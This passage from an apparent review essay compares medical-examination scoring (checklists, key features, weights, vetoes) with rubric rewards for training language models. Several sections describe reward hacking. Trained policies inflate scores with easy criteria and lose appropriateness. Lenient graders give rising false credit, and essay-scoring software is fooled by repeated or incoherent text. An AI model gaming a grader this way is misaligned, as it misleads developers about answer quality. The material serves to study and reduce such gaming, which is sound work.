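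There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded every utterance in videotaped interviews by groups of the same sizes and levels. Questions made up 76 per cent of the students' utterances and 67 per cent of the physicians'. The rest included empathy, explanations and summaries of what the patient had said, but only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. The physicians may therefore have lost marks partly because they did useful things that weren't on the checklist. That would be a rubric omission, which deleting unimportant questions wouldn't fix.

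Later studies are more favorable to checklists. In 2019 Wood and Pugh compared checklists with overall ratings at 27 stations, using residents in their first to fourth years of training. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations. At only one station, overall ratings rose but checklist scores did not. The study weakens the general claim that checklists can't detect growing expertise, but all its participants were still in training, whereas the low scores in the 1999 study came from physicians who had finished training.

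A 2015 systematic review covered 45 studies that scored simulated tasks with both checklists and overall ratings. Markers agreed with each other about equally well on checklists (0.81, where 1 is perfect) and overall ratings (0.78), and the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Overall ratings were more stable from one station to the next, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. Most of the studies were about surgery, endoscopy or resuscitation, where leaving out a step is more likely to be a mistake than it is in a diagnostic interview. The 1999 result probably applies best to tasks where expertise is largely knowing what to leave out.

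Overall ratings also have weaknesses. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* analysed 1,587 candidates at two stations of a medical licensing examination, one on depression and one on delirium. At each station, one physician completed a checklist and another a rating scale. The items on the rating scales were more consistent with each other, at 0.87 and 0.79 compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. But the ratings correlated most strongly with a separate mark for how the candidate interacted with the patient. A pleasant manner may have raised the scores for clinical skill too, which would make the ratings more consistent but less valid.

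Ratings also depend on the rater's knowledge. Regehr et al. (1998) found that experts' overall ratings were more valid than checklists, and that adding a checklist did not improve the ratings. Those examiners already knew what a good performance looked like. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human rubrics suggests that language models often lack such a standard for a given task.

### Keeping the items that decide the case

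Examiners who want the consistency of a checklist can remove the items that reward only thoroughness. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 155 final-year medical students in Chicago. Teachers at four medical schools had written six cases with checklists of about 20 items each. Four clinicians then chose the items that distinguished the competing diagnoses in each case. The researchers scored the same performances with the full lists and with the chosen items.

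| Measure | Full checklist | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated patients' marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination measures how strongly success on an item is associated with a high overall score. Internal consistency measures how similarly the items rank students. It normally falls when a test gets shorter, so its rise suggests that the removed items added mostly noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that such items add construct-irrelevant variance because students can perform them without thinking.

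The generalisability coefficient, which estimates how well the scores would hold up under other testing conditions, barely improved. None of the four measures shows that students who score high on the selected items are better at diagnosing patients.

The relevance ratings did not differ significantly between the two sets of items. A panel that voted on relevance, as in Lawshe's method, might therefore have kept the full list. The clinicians separated the items by asking the narrower question of whether the result would favour one diagnosis over another.

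A smaller experiment with 45 residents suggests that deleting items isn't always enough. The researchers calculated how many ten-item stations an examination would need to reach a reliability of 0.8. The original checklists needed 15 stations, and removing the items that internists considered non-discriminating left the number at 15. Adding missing items supported by research evidence reduced it to 14, and keeping only discriminating items with such evidence reduced it to 11. Evidence was thus a better guide than expert opinion to which items matter, and the original checklists omitted useful items as well as including unhelpful ones.

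A checklist's length seems to do little harm by itself when the marker is attentive. Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, asked 57 emergency physicians to mark videos using checklists of either 20 or 40 items. On the 20 items common to both, the physicians were 85.6 per cent accurate with the short list and 84.5 per cent with the long one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A grader that receives each criterion in a separate request should also cope with long lists, although this experiment was not designed to test that. The stronger objection to long lists is that unimportant items count towards the score.

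Short lists of critical decisions can still produce unreliable scores. Dankbaar and colleagues studied an emergency-care test whose checklists had 8 to 11 such decisions, including whether the doctor recognised a blocked airway. Eight examiners marked videos of 22 residents. Their agreement was 0.30 on whether the decisions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely, compared with 0.50 for an overall rating. The examiners came from different specialties and disagreed about which items were relevant. Residents had also averaged over 90 per cent on the checklists for both cases used in the comparison, so the low agreement may partly reflect how little the residents differed.

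### Key-feature problems

The idea of scoring only decisive steps goes back to written medical examinations. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a popular format took candidates through a single patient's history, examination, tests and diagnosis, and one problem could last 90 minutes. Farmer and Page recount in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills* (2005) that its scoring often rewarded thorough data gathering over good decisions, and that experienced doctors were expected to outperform junior ones but did not. In 1987, Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed testing only a problem's key features, the few steps critical to resolving it.

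Farmer and Page illustrate the method with a care-home cook who has had severe watery diarrhoea for a day and whose blood pressure drops when she stands. The key features of the problem are recognising that she is dehydrated, treating it, and considering whether she could infect others. The first question asks the candidate to list up to three clinical problems to focus on immediately. "Dehydration" earns the mark, but a candidate who lists more than three problems gets no marks for the question. The last question allows up to four further measures and gives one mark each for hygiene precautions, notifying the health authority, stool cultures and time off work.

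The format limits the number of answers, so candidates can't write down everything they can think of. Most rubric rewards have no equivalent limit. The format also has rules for combining criteria, under which one missing or dangerous answer forfeits the marks for a question.

Shorter problems let a test include more cases in the same time. A single 90-minute case, however many items it contains, is weak evidence of how a doctor would handle a different disease. Farmer and Page report that key-feature tests can reach a reliability of 0.8 in four hours because they sample many cases. A short list for each case can therefore cover more of the construct than a long one. The same trade-off applies to language models. A developer with 12,000 grader requests can check 12 criteria on each of 1,000 answers or 4 criteria on each of 3,000.

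Farmer and Page think the hardest part of choosing key features, for new writers, is distinguishing critical steps from merely appropriate ones, which usually takes a group discussion. They also advise writers to consider where candidates at the relevant stage of training are likely to go wrong. Examining bodies do not rely on the format alone. The Medical Council of Canada combined it with a multiple-choice test, and the Australian college for general practitioners added both a written test and an OSCE.

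### Evidence from language models

Clinicians' written answers are short too. For *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts wrote answers that averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers. These word counts don't show whether expert answers would do badly on a long rubric, as the experienced physicians did in 1999, and the closest available comparison suggests otherwise.

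*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 413 business questions, collected from 47 experts, with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. On a subset of 33 questions, expert-written answers met 94.9 per cent of the requirements and were the evaluators' first choice 74 per cent of the time. The best model met 61.9 per cent across the full set. But the experts who wrote these answers had also written the questions and checklists, and had revised them until a language model's answers failed enough of the requirements. The result shows that good answers can do well on a short list of essentials, but it is weak evidence of how experts would score on thirty criteria they had never seen.

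Arnal and colleagues also compared the formats directly. Two experts judged each model answer using the checklist, a five-part rating scale and a ranking by preference. The experts' rankings agreed most when they used the checklist, at 0.43 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.35 for the ratings and 0.34 for the preferences. But each expert's preferences matched their own ratings (0.77) better than their own checklist results (0.67). The checklist was thus more consistent between experts but further from each expert's own opinion of the answer. Part of the match between ratings and preferences may only reflect experts trying to keep their own judgements consistent.

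A fixed list improves consistency even more for language models. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, correlation between model graders rose from 0.35 with free-form ratings to 0.82 with a checklist of five to eight criteria. The comparison did not include human experts, so it does not show whether the graders were right.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how adding criteria affects grading. Language models graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems, and a report had to pass every check. With 2, 4 and 6 hand-written checks, the grader caught 52, 74 and 100 per cent of the flawed reports, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8 per cent. The person who wrote these checks knew which flaws the researchers had planted, so the perfect catch rate is unsurprising. A list of 12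 model-written checks also caught every flaw but passed only 4.2 per cent of the correct reports. Most of the wrongly failed checks required things outside the task, such as advice on fixing a weakness. When giving an overall verdict without a rubric, the main grader was too lenient and passed every report that omitted a finding.

The same pattern appeared on answers that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Going from three generic checks to ten raised the share of unfaithful answers caught from 92.5 to only 95.0 per cent, but cut the share of faithful answers passed from 77.5 to 41.2 per cent. Some of the added checks forbade ordinary inferences that the annotators had accepted. The loss would be smaller under a weighted sum, where an unnecessary criterion takes a few points off a good answer instead of failing it. These experiments support the medical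 finding that the content of the extra items matters more than their number.

### Two meanings of discrimination

Developers can also shorten a rubric automatically, by looking for criteria that separate one answer from another. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a standard model from educational testing. It gives the probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ as

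$$P_j(z) = F\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. An answer whose quality equals $b_j$ has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and a larger $a_j$ makes that chance change more sharply with quality. A network predicts both values from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates them. The method then spends its grader requests on the criteria that should be most informative about the current answers.

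With half the usual number of criteria, this method scored within 0.1 percentage points of standard training with all of them. The score was the percentage of rubric criteria that the policy's answers met, averaged over four datasets. Half a list can therefore replace the whole list in training, but this score doesn't measure whether the whole list covers the construct.

Yudkowsky's clinicians looked for items that separate two diagnoses, whereas statistical discrimination measures how well an item separates answers that do well on the rest of the rubric from answers that do badly. The two kinds of discrimination went together in the Chicago study, but they could diverge for a criterion against burying urgent advice, which Rubricon's filter might also delete. Yazdani and colleagues' model assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. If long answers met most of the other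 criteria but buried urgent advice, the model would probably treat that criterion as uninformative.

A criterion can also fail to discriminate because almost every answer meets it. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training AI agents on long tasks, removes criteria that rarely discriminate before training. One of the 21 that remained, "Uses allowed tools only", was failed by 2.8 per cent of 720 sample attempts. Such a criterion has little effect on GRPO while nearly all answers meet it, but if it were deleted, nothing would penalise the policy for breaking the rule later. Developers who remove criteria on statistical grounds should keep a separate list of requirements that must stay, however rarely answers fail them.

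### Which format suits which construct

A long checklist is appropriate when completeness is the goal, as in the lawyers' checks of contracts or GAMUT's factual questions, because each missing item is a fault. When an answer has to support a decision, a shorter list covers the construct better, since many true statements make no difference to what the reader should do. A rubric writer can test each criterion by asking whether an answer that failed it would leave the reader with a worse decision. In the car-accident rubric, "lists concrete urgent warning signs" passes this test, but "states that the pain follows a car accident" fails because the user has just said so.

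Overall ratings suit qualities that experts recognise but can't break into parts, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story works. These ratings need expert judges, or at least a grader given a detailed standard. A compromise is to show the grader the whole checklist and ask for one score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this recovered nearly 40 per cent of the quality that training on summed criteria had lost.

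The case for using decisive criteria as a training reward is still largely inferred from examinations. Medical candidates do not see the scoring key and sit the examination only a few times, so they have to prepare for the whole subject. A policy, however, gets thousands of scored attempts and can learn which few criteria are scored. If the reward for fever advice covered only the baby's age and the warning signs, the policy could become less accurate about medicine doses without losing a point. A developer who shortens the reward therefore still needs the longer checklist, or an expert's overall rating, to check the answers that training produces.

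## Combining criteria into one score

Adding up points can give the worse answer the higher score even when the rubric includes the decisive criterion, as in the car-accident example. Messick called a good match between the combining rule and the construct "structural fidelity", a term he took from the psychologist Jane Loevinger.

Messick's algebra example shows how a total score can be a poor match for the skills a course requires. One student is excellent at equations but can't handle fractions, and another is fairly good at both. They can earn the same total, although a calculus course needs both skills. Messick mentions two alternatives, a separate pass mark for each skill or a minimum level across all the prerequisites, but leaves open whether either would place students better.

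Conjunctive rules require success on every part, and many examinations combine them with compensatory totals. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, where trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80 per cent of the others. The choice of rule doesn't always change the pass rate. In a surgical examination reported in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 9 of 13 trainees passed on the total alone, and 9 passed when they also had to pass at least half of the eight stations. Compensatory totals also tend to be more reliable, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, probably because one unlucky mark can't determine the outcome.

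### Why a sum favours the cheapest criteria

The combining rule matters more when a policy is trained on the score. A sum gives fixed credit for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to drink fluids. If the two have equal weights, they earn the same reward. But the urgency decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the model already produces reminders easily. A policy can therefore raise its reward fastest by adding reminders, although this incentive doesn't prove that training must end there.

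GRPO may strengthen the effect, since it learns only from criteria on which the sampled answers differ. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often answers differed in 122,768 observations from training a small model on medical rubrics. In 25 per cent of cases no sampled answer met the criterion, and in 36 per cent every answer did. Hard, decisive criteria are likely to be among the 25 per cent that no answer met, where even a large weight has no effect.

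The invented example below divides ten equally weighted criteria among three phases of a medical answer. Each phase has one decisive criterion, and the rest are easy.

| | Criteria in the phase | Answer A meets | Answer B meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 1 decisive, 2 easy | all 3 | all 3 |
| Finding out missing facts | 1 decisive, 2 easy | the decisive one | the 2 easy ones |
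| Advising on care | 1 decisive, 3 easy | the decisive one | the 3 easy ones |
| **Score as a sum** | | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Score with credit only for complete phases** | | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Sum, but zero if any decisive criterion is missed** | | 0.5 | 0 |

Grouping by phase removes B's lead and leaves the two answers tied. Its main effect is to change which improvement would raise the score most. If B also met the decisive criterion about missing facts, it would gain 0.1 under the sum and 0.3 under grouping. Only the veto ranks A above B, but it would give B no credit for that improvement, because B would still miss the decisive criterion about care.

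### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether the combining rule affects what a policy learns. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical prompts, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as those the fever answer failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not grade the training answers, scored both.

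Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the training was repeated, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps. The size of the drop depends on the grader. When a model from the same family as the training grader scored the answers, coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell only 8.2. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 per cent.

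The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it satisfies the whole group:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights, counting negative weights (penalties) as positive. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer complies by avoiding it. If the answer fails any criterion in the group, the product is zero and the group adds nothing to the score.

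When criterion scores are multiplied, a small improvement on a hard criterion raises the expected score more than the same improvement on an easy one. Suppose a policy meets each of two easy criteria 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 20 per cent of the time, all independently. Meeting the hard criterion completes the group only when both easy ones are also met, which happens 81 per cent of the time. Meeting an easy criterion completes the group only when the other easy one and the hard one are also met, which happens 18 per cent of the time. Improving the hard criterion therefore raises the expected score 4.5 times as much as improving an easy one by the same amount, whereas under an equally weighted sum all three improvements would raise it equally.

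ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, which states a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. The grader reads the paragraph and gives one verdict, so no program has to multiply separate verdicts. For the car-accident prompt, the 32 criteria became four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. It also fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink, which seems harsh on an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital. Because the weights are added, listing causes counts twice as much as recognising the emergency.

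The table shows how the main variants compare. All figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the answer length allowed | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
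| Original criteria, grouped but not reworded | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Length doesn't explain the result, although the trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The choice of grader doesn't explain the result either. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores overall than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order.

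To check the training data, the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3. This suggests that the prompts and answers were sound, but it is weaker evidence about the criteria, because the model imitated the answers and was not scored against a rubric during training.

The KL penalty used in training discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning, and weaker penalties left appropriateness between 25 and 28. Combining grouping with a moderate penalty worked better. ProRubric then reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the sum under the same penalty. This is the study's most promising result, although it comes from one of only three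 penalty strengths that the researchers tried.

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Every run that grouped the criteria did better than every run that summed them, which is strong evidence that the combining rule caused part of the loss. The case for strict all-or-nothing scoring is weaker, because partial credit for each group and a single overall score for the whole checklist both worked about as well. In all these variants, the grader judges criteria together instead of awarding points for each one separately.

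Missing criteria also contributed. When the researchers added one criterion asking the answer to stay within the question and suit the person asking, the plain sum's score rose to 34.2, almost as large a gain as it got from grouping. ProRubric's score rose to 43.1 with the same criterion. The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' held-out criteria, so these gains come partly from training on something close to the test. Still, they fit Mahmoud and colleagues' view that omissions cause the problem.

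ProRubric did not restore appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Its reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can raise the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. The untrained model's high score partly reflects short, cautious answers that leave out much of what the detailed criteria require. Judges given no rubric disagreed about which model's answers were better overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

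### Where the combining rule mattered less

The researchers repeated the comparison in other fields, using four general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out material that doesn't help. Training on a sum lowered the appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. In writing it rose by 16.0, and ProRubric raised it further, by 24.3. The researchers don't explain why the writing score rose, but one possible reason is that writing policies work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

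In science, changing only the combining rule recovered at most 3.2 of the lost points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, and a policy can't satisfy such a criterion by mentioning a term. The science rubrics also averaged 7.5 criteria per question, versus 27 to 32 in the other fields, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's length and style.

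Grouping criteria can also be wrong for the construct. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a scholarly topic, ProRubric scored 61.1, lower than the sum's 62.9. An answer that lists nine of ten relevant methods is nearly as useful as one that lists all ten, so a rule that gave no credit because one method was missing would have poor structural fidelity.

### What weights can change

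A simpler remedy is to keep the sum and give the decisive criteria more weight. In the invented example, answer A scores higher than B once each decisive criterion weighs more than 2.5 times as much as an easy one. With a weight of 3, A scores 11/16, or 0.69, and B scores 10/16, or 0.63.

Real rubrics have many easy criteria. The reweighting experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. But only 13.5 per cent of the criteria were critical. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have made up about 38 per cent of the positive total after tripling. A policy could still earn most of the points from the other criteria, which may be why appropriateness did not improve.

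Several studies had found that weighting items hardly affects an examination's reliability or overall pass rate. This is unsurprising when candidates who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, because most sensible weights then produce similar rankings. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, looked instead at individual students. They rescored a final-year medical examination, replacing expert-chosen weights with simple marks, and compared which students passed outright and which had to sit further stations.

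Reliability was 0.69 with the experts' weights and 0.68 without them. The pass-fail result changed for eight students, or 3 per cent. But nearly all students were far from the pass mark, and Homer and colleagues estimate that the result changed for about 30 per cent of the borderline group. The expert weights also agreed slightly better with examiners' overall grades. Neither finding shows that the changed decisions were more accurate. The simpler scheme also removed credit for partly successful performances, which may explain some of the difference.

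Small differences in weight may matter more for a reward than for a test. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and their scores may differ by only a few points, so a small change in weights can change their ranking, just as it can change whether a borderline student passes. Across a whole class, weights matter little because students who do well on one item tend to do well on the others. Training can break this correlation, since a policy can learn the easy criteria without improving on the hard ones.

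The weight a developer gives a criterion may also differ from the criterion's actual influence on the policy. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied graders that give each criterion a continuous score rather than a yes or no. They define a criterion's reward gain as the grader's average score for answers that actually meet the criterion minus its average for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose a grader averages 0.9 for answers that name a drug and 0.1 for those that don't, but 0.6 for clear explanations and 0.4 for unclear ones. If the developer gave both criteria equal weight, naming the drug counts four times as much as clarity.

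Correcting the gains made rankings worse. With one grader, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, even though the correction used the true labels. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the grader's errors on that criterion. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers. They defined the right order by how many criteria each answer truly meets, so the experiment tests whether a score reflects the rubric, without checking that the rubric describes good advice.

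### Vetoes for critical errors

Some failures are serious enough that no number of other points should make up for them. In the Norwegian nursing examination that *The Storm Within* describes, students needed 60 per cent at each station, but giving an injection without checking the patient's identity meant automatic failure. Rubric writers often intend something similar but don't use a scoring rule that enforces it. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that drafted their rubrics that leaving out an essential item "invalidates the response", yet they scored essential items as part of a weighted sum.

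Several newer rewards include a veto, which sets the score to zero when an answer fails certain criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the grader checked answers, so the gain doesn't show how much the veto contributed. *CARE* (2026) limits its veto to a set of constraints against reward hacking. It multiplies the weighted sum by the verdicts on these constraints, so breaking any one of them cancels the reward.

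The main risk of combining criteria into one score, as licensing examiners know, is that good marks on some criteria can offset a critical error on another. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, analysed a dental examination in which certain errors, such as leaving decay in a tooth, meant automatic failure. On three of the four procedures, critical errors alone caused 22 of the 31 failures, so only nine attempts would have failed without that rule.

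The veto may have caught dangerous dentists whom the total score would have passed, or it may have failed some competent ones. The examiners' low agreement is a concern, since a second examiner confirmed only 40 per cent of the critical errors reported across all four procedures. To protect candidates, the examination counted an error only if at least two of three examiners saw it.

A language model grader's errors do more damage when criteria carry a veto, so that failing one sets the whole score to zero. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. On a ten-criterion rubric with a maximum score of 1, a perfect answer then loses an average of 0.05 if the criteria are summed. If three of the criteria carry a veto, 14 per cent of perfect answers score zero, and if all ten do, 40 per cent score zero. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026)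 points out that independent errors partly cancel in a sum. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each criterion would cut the 14 per cent to about 2 per cent. Asking the same model three times would help less, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Vetoes can also leave too few differences in reward to learn from. If a policy meets each of three decisive criteria 20 per cent of the time, independently, fewer than 1 per cent of its answers meet all three. In a group of eight answers, the chance that any scores above zero is only 6 per cent. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups, because all their rewards are equal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar loss in a search task, where a binary reward left only 6.5 per cent of groups with any difference between answers. The loss was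 smaller in ProRubric's single-group version, but the answers within about two thirds of groups still received identical rewards.

A softer rule can reduce both problems. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, observe that some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. For example, an answer shouldn't earn points for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such links in advance and then discounts the dependent criterion. With a single prerequisite, the adjusted score is

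$$\hat q_i = p_i\left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the grader's original score for the dependent criterion, $\hat q_j$ is the score for the prerequisite, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 for the use of evidence but only 0.3 for the facts, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict rule would count nothing.

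Lv and colleagues trained the same model with each rule and changed nothing else. On a HealthBench test, the sum scored 56.7, the strict rule 54.6 and GEAR 62.9. Placing the links at random gave 55.8, so the gain depended on identifying real prerequisites. In human-labelled cases, the strict rule kept 0.231 of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 0.648 for GEAR. The benchmark scores come from rubrics like those used in training, so they don't show whether GEAR would have avoided the loss of appropriateness. In a blind comparison, however, human annotators preferred answers from the GEAR-trained model to those from the model trained with the sum in 73 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties.

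A full veto is easier to justify when a program can check the requirement. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, gives zero for failing any mandatory criterion. It uses fixed checks to test whether the agent took the required actions, and the grader can't overrule the results. Requirements such as recognising an emergency need judgement, so before giving them a veto, a developer should measure how often the grader wrongly fails good answers and how many of the untrained policy's answers would score above zero.

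## Checking that the grader applies each criterion in full

When a grader gives credit for half-met criteria, the policy trains on an easier rubric than the one the author wrote. Testing organisations had a similar problem when they began marking essays by computer.

### What essay-scoring software measured

Automated essay scoring dates from 1966, when a system called Project Essay Grade used simple text features as stand-ins for writing quality. One of its successors is e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test. *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills* (Deane and Quinlan, 2010) describes how e-rater works. It measures grammar, usage, mechanics such as spelling, style, organisation, development, vocabulary sophistication and how well the words suit the topic. ETS chooses the feature weights that best predict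 the average score two trained people gave each essay. With those weights, e-rater predicts a human score about as well as a second human does.

Deane and Quinlan adapt their breakdown of e-rater's features from a 2009 study of its construct coverage by Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff. They also describe six traits a group of teachers identified as essential to a good essay. The features cover word choice, fluency, conventions and organisation to some extent, but may miss the other two traits, the essay's ideas and the writer's voice. ETS lists the quality of an argument and the truth of its claims among the things human raters can judge. Barkaoui and Woodworth add that automated scoring systems may apply different criteria from human raters, or weight the same criteria differently.

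The scores still matched human ones because the traits are correlated. Students who spell and build sentences easily have more attention left for their ideas, so e-rater could predict the quality of the ideas without measuring it. This works as long as the essays come from people who are trying to write well.

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) studied essays written to fool the scoring software. According to a summary by the NCTE, the American association of English teachers, two human readers came within one point of each other 92 per cent of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65 per cent of the time. E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low, and it gave a 6, the top mark, to an essay that repeated the same paragraphs over and over.

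Later versions of ETS's system flag such repetition and send the essay to a human rater, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report. But other weaknesses remained. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program built to show that incoherent prose could earn high scores from several scoring systems if it contained the right features. In 2018, ETS researchers responded with a flag for essays written by that program.

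A language model grader reads the whole text and can, in principle, judge an argument. But when a policy trains on its grades, the grader is tested harder than e-rater was.

### Measuring false credit as training goes on

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much credit a grader gives wrongly during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then trained a fresh copy with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They repeated both runs on science prompts. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a panel that was not used in training and graded answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training grader, so any gap between their scores must come from how they applied the criteria.

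Their exploitation rate asks what share of newly earned credit the panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in U_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $E_t$ is the exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. The set $C_t$ contains the criteria, across all test prompts, that the training grader credits at this checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. $U_t$ contains the criteria in $C_t$ that all three panel members judge the answer to fail.

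Suppose the training grader newly credits three criteria from the car-accident rubric, with weights of 10, 8 and 7. The panel accepts the two with lower weights but unanimously rejects the one weighted 10, "lists concrete urgent warning signs", because the answer only advises the patient to watch for serious symptoms. The exploitation rate is then 10/25, or 40 per cent.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

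False credit also limited what the policy learned. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Its training reward did not show this turning point, but Mahmoud and colleagues could detect it from the policy's log-probabilities. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 at the same step.

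The upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Even if a policy learned nothing, its answers would vary from one checkpoint to the next, and some of the new credits would be grader mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but the rates are lower bounds only if those rejections are correct.

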